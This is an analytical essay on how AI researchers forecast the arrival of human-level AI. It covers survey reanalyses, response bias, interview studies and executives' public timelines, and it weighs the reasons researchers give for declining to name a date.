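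### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski made three changes to the calculation. He used the more flexible curves, took the median probability for each year instead of the mean, and treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question. Because more people had answered about HLMI, he resampled the FAOL answers to give both groups equal weight.

| Forecast (2023 data) | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
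|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts' method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, AI Impacts' method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His code gives 2110 for the FAOL date that Grace and colleagues published as 2116.)

In his summary, the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This "median expert" is a statistical construction. No respondent had to give a probability for either year, and the middle answers for the two years may come from different people.

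Pooling the two questions moves the 50% date to 2073, a year that neither question gives by itself, while using the median has its largest effect at the early and late ends of the forecast. The pooled forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either original forecast. Pooling alone could not have done that, because an average over both groups would have to reach 80% between 2110 and 2843. The median reaches 80% sooner because it is unaffected by how low the most sceptical answers are. It also rises more slowly at first, because it is unaffected by how high the most confident answers are.

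Adamczewski has high confidence in the flexible curves, which make almost no difference, and moderate confidence in pooling. The narrow range from 2048 to 2103 depends on using the median, but he has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement on the mean. He chose it partly for convenience, because taking the median probability for each year gives the same result as taking the median year for each probability.

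Whether to pool depends on why the two dates differ. If HLMI and FAOL describe the same event in different words, pooling them is as reasonable as combining the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which AI Impacts has always done. If the FAOL group was instead forecasting adoption, 2073 combines forecasts of two different events. Weighting the two wordings equally is also a judgement, because the data don't show that they deserve the same trust.

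### Who answers

All of these calculations use only the answers AI Impacts received, and most of the researchers it wrote to did not respond. The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. These rates aren't unusual. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which had a median response rate of 26%. That analysis predicted a rate of about 10% for surveys mailed to more than 20,000 people. AI Impacts also points to a similar 2025 survey of AI researchers that had a 4% response rate.

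A low response rate skews the results only if the people who answer have different opinions from those who don't. In a comment under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one reader argued that they probably do, because many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks of AI, may not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently.

AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". But the invitation linked to earlier rounds and listed the organisers' affiliations, so recipients could have found out more. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and recalls that a few wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. Some people also stay away because they object to this kind of research.

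The team then looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Since researchers who studied in Asia expect HLMI about 11 years earlier than others, their underrepresentation should make the surveyed date slightly too late, probably by less than a year. Citation counts had no significant effect on HLMI dates, but the groups compared had only 50 to 65 people, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

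To find out whether enthusiasts dominated the sample, AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about these subjects before. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% said so about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Most respondents were therefore unlikely to have a special interest. This is less reassuring if "a lot" also counts, because 1,113 people, about 40% of the sample, chose either "a lot" or "a great deal" on social impacts. The figure for people who didn't respond is unknown.

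AI Impacts' best evidence against bias comes from answers about risk. Respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of AI gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as the whole sample did. The dates could still be biased, because interest in AI could affect the two answers differently. Müller and Bostrom's poll gives a rough idea of how large that bias could be. Attendees of AGI conferences gave a median date about ten years earlier than the other groups did. If a tenth of ESPAI's respondents were similar enthusiasts, leaving them out would move the date by only about a year.

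A subtler difference between those who answer and those who don't could matter more, because the second group is much larger. If the 85% who didn't respond would have given HLMI by 2047 an average probability ten points lower, the true average for that year would be 41.5% instead of 50%. The HLMI forecast rises by about two points a year before 2047 and more slowly afterwards, so it would reach 50% at least four years later. Grace suggests testing for this by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra respondents answer differently. Until someone does that, an error of several years in either direction is possible. That would still be smaller than the 17-year gap between the two question formats, and far smaller than the 69-year gap between the questions about tasks and occupations.

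### Reading a headline year

The average of many individual probability curves crosses 50% in 2047, for one of two similar questions and on the assumption that nothing badly disrupts science. The 50% is an average of probabilities, not the share of AI researchers who expect human-level AI by 2047. Researchers might not give the same date if asked in another way, and Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on this subject "undefined or unstable" because it depends so heavily on the wording. The figure is still evidence that in late 2023 a large group of AI researchers took the arrival of such machines within a few decades seriously, at least when the question was about tasks.

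Adamczewski looked at 20 papers citing the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both, so readers who know only the headline date rarely learn that the survey asked a second question. An author can accurately quote the HLMI date of 2047 to argue that human-level AI is close, or the FAOL date of 2116 to argue that it is far off.

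Adamczewski advises summarizing the results with two points on the curve, never with only the year when the chance reaches 50%. In his own summary, surveyed experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but likely (80%) by 2103. This at least shows the uncertainty, although AI Impacts' own method would give a wider range.

Changes between survey rounds are easier to interpret than the dates themselves, because the wording's effect on the HLMI answers should be about the same each time. The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 is therefore better evidence of how researchers' views were changing than the 2047 date is of what those views were.

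## Who names a year and who declines, in interviews and public statements

Researchers who would rather not give a year or a percentage mostly don't appear in survey results. In an interview they can refuse, hedge or change their minds halfway through, so interviews give a better idea of how willing researchers are to name a date. Most of those asked about timing have given some indication of it, but few have named a year.

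### Anonymous guesses and wide ranges

The writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent figures in AI for *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis. He asked each of them for the year by which there would be a 50% chance that human-level AI existed. Five declined despite his "best persuasive efforts". Sixteen gave a year but did not want their names printed next to it. Only two answered on the record. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200.

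The two named guesses were also the earliest and latest of the 18, and the other 16 were anonymous. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), a report on the book, opened with the two named guesses. Brooks called Kurzweil's date "nonsense" and expected machines to be about as smart as a mouse by then. Three of the anonymous guesses fell between 2036 and 2040, seven between 2068 and 2098, and six between 2118 and 2188. The average of all 18 was 2099 and the median was 2093.

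Most of these years are less exact than they look. Thirteen of the 18 guesses fall a multiple of ten years after the 2018 interviews, including 2068 (50 years), 2118 (100) and 2168 (150). Three of the others are round calendar years (2040, 2080 and 2200). Many of the people Ford asked were probably thinking "about fifty years" or "about a century".

Ford noted that his average was much later than the results of most surveys, which he put at 2040 to 2050. It was 38 years later than the date from AI Impacts' 2016 survey. The choice of people probably matters more than a few very late guesses, which can't explain the gap because the median is late too. Ford wanted the most eminent names in the field, and many of them doubted that deep learning alone would lead to human-level AI. With only 18 answers, each one also has a large effect on the average. Replacing the two people who said 2168 with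 two who said 2040 would have made it 14 years earlier.

Vael Gates used a method closer to a survey, interviewing 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 and putting the results online as *Interviews*. Gates picked 92 of them at random from papers submitted to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. Most of the 97 were early in their careers, and the median age was about 30.

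Gates asked about "very general capable systems", perhaps with the cognitive abilities to replace all current human jobs, such as an AI chief executive or an AI scientist. Gates first described how money, talent, better algorithms and better hardware might eventually produce such systems, with or without a fundamentally new approach, then asked whether this would ever happen and, if so, when. Nobody had to name a year, and Gates's team sorted the answers into broad bands.

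| Answer given at some point in the interview | People |
|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 23 |
| In 50 to 200 years | 29 |
| In more than 200 years | 13 |
| A very wide range | 20 |
| Never | 30 |

These numbers add up to more than 97 because 21 people gave answers that fell into more than one row. Nine of them said at one point that such systems would never exist and at another gave a time when they might. A survey would have recorded a single answer from each of them and would not have shown their hesitation. The counts are approximate because one person did most of the sorting and nobody checked it systematically.

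The results of Gates's interviews look more sceptical than those of AI Impacts' survey that summer, which drew on the same two conferences and estimated a 50% chance of HLMI within 38 years. Only about a quarter of Gates's interviewees mentioned a period shorter than 50 years. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because someone who says "50 to 200 years" hasn't given a probability for an earlier date. Part of the difference may come from letting interviewees answer in their own way, since many said "never" or gave a very wide range.

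Gates's team also noticed that people who expected such systems sooner tended to have a higher h-index, a measure of how influential their publications are (an h-index of 20 means 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). But Ford's much more eminent group gave later dates than survey respondents did, so a researcher's standing doesn't seem to be consistently linked to the date they give.

### Milestones in place of dates

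By 2025 many researchers had begun to worry about a more specific event, the point at which AI can do AI research. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, based on conversations with eight researchers, noted that predictions for automating all of a researcher's tasks ranged from years to centuries. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 people, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

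None of the 14 main questions asked for a year. The interviewer asked:

- how AI would speed up AI research, and how this compared with the scenario in *AI 2027*;
- whether to expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors at an accelerating pace;
- which milestones would show that such an acceleration had begun;
- whether companies would release the systems that made it possible or keep them for their own use;
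- how serious the risks were, and which "red lines" should trigger a response from governments or developers.

Field and colleagues don't count how many people volunteered a date, but they print two answers that come close to giving one. In one, a scientist at a leading AI company cited METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long the tasks take a human. The scientist thought this length had been doubling every four months since 2024 and that agents might need five more doublings to handle 40-hour tasks. "If that's true, then you can put it on a calendar," the scientist said. Five doublings at four months each would take 20 months, which leads to about spring 2027. This forecast covers one specific ability and depends on the trend continuing.

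The other answer came from a PhD student at Stanford, who expected AI to significantly improve the efficiency of training new models "within the next one or two years" but doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change the direction of a field. So someone can expect one step towards automated research to come soon and still see a major obstacle further along.

Most of the others described what they would watch for. Of the 25 transcripts, 22 include milestones or other evidence that would change the person's mind. A professor in China wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. A researcher at a nonprofit suggested an AI system that trains a small language model entirely by itself, even if it can't do so reliably. A scientist at a large technology company would be persuaded by models that got better at judging research ideas, especially in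 areas they had not been trained on.

One advantage of milestones over dates is that people who expect automated research in 2027 and people who expect it in 2050 can agree on what would count as progress and check whether it has happened. But even if they agree on every milestone, their forecasts are still decades apart, and a government needs some idea of the timing to decide how quickly to prepare.

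The company researchers and the academics differed most on how clear the path was. Most of those at the leading companies thought that steady improvements could lead to AI systems that do AI research. Academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome, though some agreed with the company researchers, including one professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), a later essay about the same interviews, reports that 12 of the 21 people who clearly addressed this question expected current trends to continue until AI matched human AI researchers. Those who believed in self-improving AI often thought it was "a few years away", which could mean two years or seven.

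All the company researchers said that their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, and that their employers encouraged it. A PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". To explain the divide, interviewees suggested that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to join the companies, where they then see that progress first-hand, and that the companies want to impress investors.

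The interviews can't show how common any of these views is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven agreed. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations, and many of the rest had published or presented work on closely related subjects. Twenty of the 25 ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, but most of the group had already thought about the subject. The interviews are more useful for showing how people reason. When a survey respondent writes "2040", readers can't tell whether it comes from a trend, a missing idea or a vague feeling. The scientist with the calendar said which trend the forecast depended on, so others can check whether it continues.

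### Answering in front of an audience

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, has declined to name a date but has given a rough timeframe. When Ford asked him for a prediction in 2018, he said it felt "quite futile" to give a number, because AGI depended on conceptual breakthroughs that nobody could schedule. Ford then asked whether he expected AGI in his lifetime, and Russell replied that when pressed he would sometimes say it would happen in his children's lifetime. He admitted this was "hedging a bit", since new technology might extend their lives considerably.

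*Can artificial superintelligence match its hype* (Dihal, 2020) retells a story from Russell's book *Human Compatible*. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2015, someone asked Russell when superintelligent AI might arrive. He guessed that it would come within his children's lifetime, but stressed that this was "strictly off the record" and that the meeting's rules did not allow anyone to attribute remarks to him. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* published an article quoting him, illustrated with rampaging Terminator robots.

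Russell's guess was cautious for the time. The economist Robin Hanson's review of the book, *Russell's Human Compatible*, quotes him as calling the arrival of superintelligent AI "inherently unpredictable" and then giving a timeline of "say eighty years", which Russell considered more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. Eighty years from the book's publication in 2019 is 2099, which is also the average in Ford's survey. The newspaper had written an alarming story about a forecast that most surveyed researchers would have thought late.

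Stuart Russell told the NZ Herald that superintelligent machines would arrive "in my kid's lifetime", but he added that he was probably wrong. The newspaper took the phrase to mean 70 or 80 years. In an interview about his BBC *Reith Lectures*, he said that general-purpose AI was plausible within "our lifetimes or in the lifetimes of our children". Researchers who don't want to give a year can use lifetimes to suggest that the event might affect people their listeners know, while leaving room for almost any date this century.

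*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes experts who were willing to talk about decades but not about the next two years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, recalls a conference panel of famous AI researchers. Most of them agreed that AGI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years.

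Nobody spoke at first, then two of the panelists answered, more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. One suggested a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other chose Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems were then getting 50% to 60% right, and the panelist felt confident that none would reach 80% or 90% within two years. Within a few months, a new system had reached about 70%. The prediction was still correct when Yudkowsky wrote his essay, with about a year left. Language models passed 80% in 2019, probably some months after the deadline.

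Yudkowsky concluded that the panelists' confidence about the distant future did not come from a detailed idea of how the field would progress. He argued that if they could rule out AGI for decades, they should have been able to list lesser advances that would not happen in the next two years.

This may be true of some of them, but his question was harder than it sounds. In 2017 any of the panelists could safely have said that AI would not be running a hospital by itself within two years. But Yudkowsky had asked for the *least* impressive impossible thing, which meant finding the exact limit of what would soon be feasible. Someone can be unsure where that limit is and still have good reason to think that AGI lies far beyond it. Yudkowsky's story is also one person's recollection, and he does not name the panelists. It is better evidence that experts who had been comfortable talking about AGI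 in terms of decades had few predictions ready that anyone could check soon. Because two panelists stayed quiet, anyone who judged opinion by what was said aloud would have heard nearly unanimous agreement.

### People who name dates in public

Some people have been much less reluctant to name a year. Kurzweil had given 2029 many times before Ford asked him. He also gave it in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, as the year by which computers would match people in the areas where people were still ahead. Since 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies have also talked openly about when they expect AGI, usually within a few years.

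In August 2023 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that "human-level" AI could be two to three years away. By early 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI could arrive in the next four or five years. In October 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI within two to three years. He used the term to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Hassabis was one of the 23 people Ford interviewed in 2018, but not one of the two who named a year on the record.

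Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, has kept to nearly the same date for longer than any of them. In 2011 he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and more than twelve years later his estimate was the same. By November 2026 his provisional estimate had risen to 65%, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. By "minimal AGI" he means roughly an AI agent that can do the mental tasks people can typically do.

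| Speaker | Date of statement | What the speaker expected | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2011 | Even odds by 2028 | 2028 |
| Amodei | August 2023 | Could be two to three years away | 2025 to 2026 |
| Altman | Early 2024 | Could arrive in the next four or five years | 2028 to 2029 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Within two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |
| Legg | November 2026 | 65% before 2028 | By the end of 2027 |

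These statements differ in how much they commit the speaker to. Amodei's three years ended in August 2026, but he had said only that human-level AI *could* arrive in that time, so its absence would not prove him wrong. Legg's forecasts include a probability, so others can score them. The odds of meeting a fixed deadline should fall with each year that passes without the event, unless there is encouraging news in the meantime. Legg's odds went up, so either he found the progress of those years very encouraging or "minimal AGI" is an easier target than the one he had in mind in 2011.

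Company leaders know about unreleased systems, but they also need to attract investors and staff, and naming a near date can help with both. Their willingness to do so is therefore weak evidence of how confident other researchers are.

### Urgent, but undated

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 of them have signed. It warns that AI capabilities could start to advance faster than people can understand or control them, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Field.

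The statement gives no date. Its only comment on timing is that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". This wording is cautious because it describes the companies' belief rather than the signatories', and because "could be close" might mean six months or several years. Some signatories were more direct in their personal comments. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote that the leading companies were "very close" to AI that could outdo the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

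Amodei and Legg both signed, so at least some signatories had a date in mind. The statement probably leaves out a year because well over a thousand people had to agree on the text, and many of them would have disputed the year. It also didn't need one, because governments would need time to build the tools it asks for whether AI research is automated in 2027 or 2032. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, gave a deadline without a year in a comment on the statement, writing that the tools had to exist "before we need them".

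## Why researchers decline to give a number, and how well the reasons hold up

Some researchers decline to give a date for human-level AI because they think nobody can know it. Others have a date in mind but expect trouble, such as bad press, if they state it publicly. Better forecasting methods might persuade the first group but won't reassure the second, so the reasons need separate replies, and some hold up much better than others.

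### The target is undefined

*AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded, and its use had an immediate effect on the war. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no particular level of capability stands out as a threshold for AGI, and they expect its economic effects to take decades to spread.

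They also find a fault in every kind of definition. OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work" describes the state of the world as much as it describes an AI system. However capable an AI is, whether it can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. Other definitions require real understanding or reasoning, which are hard to observe in a machine. Definitions based on test scores are easy to check, but developers can build systems that do well on the tests without being much use elsewhere.

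Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has also questioned AGI as a target. In Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he points to AI's "jagged intelligence", meaning it is very strong at some things and weak at others. He says that some systems may already have dangerous capabilities and that scientists should therefore test for them.

This is a good reason not to answer "When will we get AGI?", but a weaker reason not to date a defined milestone. Sarma and colleagues note that "all tasks at human expert level" is a coherent standard however uneven AI's abilities are. Unevenness does make progress hard to judge, because a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be close to the standard or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

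Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted a precisely defined forecast. The forecasting site Metaculus asked whether machines would match people on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science before 2040, and more than 1,300 forecasters together put the chance at 96%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay in their newsletter (now called *AI as Normal Technology*), Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure but objected that exam results are weak evidence of whether AI can replace workers. So they mainly object to milestones that are easy to check but don't matter much. AI Impacts' definition of HLMI avoids that problem, though it would be harder to tell when machines had met it.

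Most researchers have an opinion about AGI even without an agreed definition. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 AI researchers whether AGI was inevitable, deliberately leaving the term undefined (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). About 51% agreed and 24% disagreed, although they can't all have had the same definition in mind, and 25% chose neither.

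### Nobody has a basis for a probability

Since Frank Knight's work in 1921, economists have distinguished risk, where past cases or a known mechanism supply the odds, from uncertainty, where nothing does. In 1937 John Maynard Keynes wrote that on some matters there is no scientific basis for calculating a probability, and concluded, "We simply do not know." Russell made a similar point when he told Ford that nobody could schedule the breakthroughs AGI would need.

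In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor examine probability estimates for the risk that AI causes human extinction. They accept two ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to use past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. The other is to use a theory, as scientists do when they work out from thousands of recorded small asteroid impacts how often a very large one should occur. They find no close precedent for an AI catastrophe and no equally trustworthy theory. Some forecasters have tried to build a theory of when AGI will arrive, but they had to assume that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor call probabilities without precedents or a theory behind them "feelings dressed up as numbers".

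Only part of this argument about extinction forecasts applies to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. The essay's calculation about very rare events compares a perfect forecaster with one who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the second forecaster was worse. That is a serious problem for anyone trying to tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but it matters much less for human-level AI by 2050, since most people who give a probability for that give a much larger one. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting AI milestones, because someone who has predicted earlier milestones well has shown some skill at predicting later ones.

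The lack of close precedents does apply to human-level AI. But Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that some scholars see every event as unique in some way, and whether it has precedents depends on what a forecaster compares it with. No country had left the euro when Greece seemed about to in 2015, but forecasters could still look at how often negotiations fail or how often countries withdraw from international agreements. The comparisons for human-level AI, such as how long other long-sought technologies took, are looser and support only a very wide range of dates.

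A very wide range is still a forecast. Most researchers who decline to give a number would be astonished if machines could do all human work by next week, and less surprised if they could by 2100. Someone who says "10% by 2035, 50% by 2070, and a 15% chance that it never happens" claims very little knowledge and avoids the false precision of "37% by 2041".

The objection still has some force, because two equally well-informed people could give 5% and 60% for the same year, and nobody could yet show whose estimate was better supported. A listener would learn more about the forecaster than about AI from such a number. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their evidence and method along with the number, which is a better remedy than withholding it.

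### What is lost when people use words instead

Researchers who refuse to give a number usually say something like "not soon" or "in my children's lifetime" instead, and listeners then supply their own numbers.

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) that a senior State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65% in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed a much lower figure. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

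Ten years later a similar misunderstanding did real damage. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success, but they told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good.

Kent drew up a table that gave each phrase a number. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted, and one complained of "bogus precision". In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed how people understood such phrases. People largely agreed about "probable" and a few equivalent phrases, but disagreed a good deal about others.

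The Bay of Pigs story comes from *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), which measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are expressed in vague language. The team used 888,328 percentage forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 geopolitical questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. They sorted the forecasts into a few broad categories, replaced each one with the midpoint of its category, and recalculated the Brier scores.

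With only two categories, "unlikely" and "likely", every forecast becomes 25% or 75%. A 5% forecast for an event that didn't happen has a squared error of 0.0025. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises the error to 0.0625, which is 25 times as large. The table shows how much rounding raised the average Brier score (higher is worse).

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
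| Seven phrases in official 2015 guidelines | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three categories | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two categories | 31.4% | 562.0% |

A few questions with very large losses raised these averages. The median loss with two categories was 22% for all forecasters and 142% for superforecasters. Superforecasters had the largest percentage loss because their original errors were so small.

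Giving a forecast in words rather than numbers may mostly benefit the speaker. The psychologists Ido Erev and Brent Cohen found in 1990 that people generally preferred to receive probabilities as numbers but to give them in words, which they called the "preference paradox". Speakers may worry that a number will make them look foolish, but listeners seem fairly tolerant. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and then rated it or chose between advisers. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. Chicago Booth Review mentions one exception, that people disliked it when a confident-sounding adviser added "probably".

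Some of these findings apply better than others to an event that may be decades away. Kent's applies, because people can misread "a serious possibility" just as easily when the event is fifty years off. Gaertig and Simmons' probably applies too, although people weighing advice for their own forecast may be more patient than people reading a headline.

The rounding results apply least to AGI forecasts. People made the forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data can't show whether the results hold for forecasts several years ahead. A forecaster who can't tell a 30% chance from a 40% chance loses no accuracy by rounding. Even at 76 days, most people's exact percentages were barely more accurate than seven well-defined phrases. A researcher forecasting AGI needn't worry about choosing between 35% and 40%, but is likely to lose accuracy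 by saying only "likely" or "unlikely". Barbara Mellers, who worked on the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", though in geopolitics she found that words and broad categories made forecasts worse.

Numbers can also affect the people who produce them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, ran experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were generally less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. But people who had to estimate the numbers themselves became more overconfident, especially if they were poor forecasters. Researchers who distrust their own judgement therefore have some reason to hesitate before giving a number.

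Kent also thought that when analysts had no evidence about the odds of an important event, they should say only that it was "possible". He wanted them to save "possible" without a modifier for such cases, so that readers would notice it and make contingency plans. Someone who gives no odds for human-level AI is following Kent's rule if they urge governments to prepare for it, but not if they treat the subject as not worth planning for.

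### Earlier predictions embarrassed the field

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, often points out that every generation of AI researchers since the 1950s has wrongly thought its new technique would lead to human-level machines. LeCun still gives rough timeframes, but others cite the same history as a reason not to give a date. In Britain, the government cut funding for most AI research after the mathematician James Lighthill reported in 1973 that AI had not lived up to its promises. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, which found that experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to earlier predictions that had failed.

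This history is a good argument against confident dates, including late ones. Researchers have also made forecasts that were too late, since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem more than twenty years before they expected. A researcher who had given Simon's 1985 deadline a modest probability would have little to be embarrassed about today.

Declining to give a number also makes it harder for the field to improve. Without a record of forecasts, researchers can't learn from how earlier ones turned out, and outsiders can't tell which forecasters deserve attention.

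### A date will be quoted without its caveats

Russell has good reason to think so, since a newspaper turned his off-the-record guess at Davos into a story with killer robots. Readers of *AI 2027* took its authors' most likely year for a firm prediction. People also interpret the same number differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 15% and thought this made her a techno-optimist. They would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

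But Russell hadn't named a year at Davos, and that didn't protect him. Vague language gives a journalist more freedom to choose the meaning.

Caveats also survive more often than researchers may fear. Scientific press releases that include caveats lead to more caveats in news coverage, according to earlier research that Gustafson and Rice review, though journalists sometimes misrepresent the uncertainty. Researchers can make a caveat harder to remove by giving probabilities for different dates. An editor can easily shorten "around 2055, though I'm very unsure" to "2055", but someone is more likely to notice if "20% by 2035 and 80% by 2090" is shortened.

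### A date feeds hype, a race or panic

O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that ask AI researchers for predictions because they think such surveys hide the uncertainty and variety of views normal in science. They instead asked researchers to name their greatest worry about AI. About 5% named hype, and 3% named existential risk. Among those who didn't think AGI was inevitable, 10% named hype.

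Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI companies' market value depends partly on their leaders' promises of AGI. They also think that talk of a finish line encourages a race between the United States and China, which they consider misguided because knowledge of how to build AI models spreads too quickly for either country to keep its lead.

A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, began as an observation and became a target. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up. Forecasts that AGI is near might attract money and staff to AI in the same way, while forecasts that it is far off might make governments complacent.

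The concern that naming a date will feed hype or start a race is more convincing for some speakers than for others. If the chief scientist of a leading company announced that AGI was two years away, rivals and investors would probably react. A professor who says "somewhere between 2035 and 2100" is unlikely to start a race, and company leaders will go on naming near dates whether or not the professor gives a forecast. If cautious researchers keep quiet because they dislike hype, the public hears mostly from people with a commercial interest in AI, so a late or very wide forecast does more to dampen hype than silence does.

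### Employers' secrets and interests limit what staff can say

People inside the leading AI companies may have the best evidence about timing but be the least free to discuss it. Sarma and colleagues think these companies hold the most informative data on how far AI is speeding up AI research, such as internal records of productivity and code changes. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, later led the work on *AI 2027*. The letter was about risks in general, but the same agreements can cover the evidence behind a forecast.

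Even a date given without explanation can reveal something about a company's unpublished research. If ten engineers at one company all moved their dates from 2032 to 2028 in the same month, competitors would guess that an experiment had gone well. Many employees also own shares in their company, so an outsider might reasonably discount any date they gave.

This is a good reason for an individual to stay silent, but it has no bearing on whether the date can be known, and it doesn't mean the insider has no view. The silence also leaves a gap in the evidence that is likely to grow. More than three quarters of the people who answered O'Donovan and colleagues worked at universities or research organisations, and the team expects researchers' voices to become harder to hear as secretive companies take over more of the field. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the companies could share their internal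 data with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium. Outsiders could then forecast from the same evidence without any employee breaking a promise.

### The date makes no difference to what people should do now

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a company's announcement of AGI would be "not an actionable event", because businesses would still have to experiment carefully to find where AI helped them, and governments would still have to help people adopt it safely. On this view, a forecast of the announcement's date would be no more useful than the announcement itself.

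This is right for some policies. Sarma and colleagues list several that are worth having whether AI transforms society in 2030 or 2050, including technical expertise in government and the ability to test new systems. But they also list others that make sense only on one timeline. Strict safety requirements that take effect soon suit short timelines, while waiting to see what happens to jobs suits long ones.

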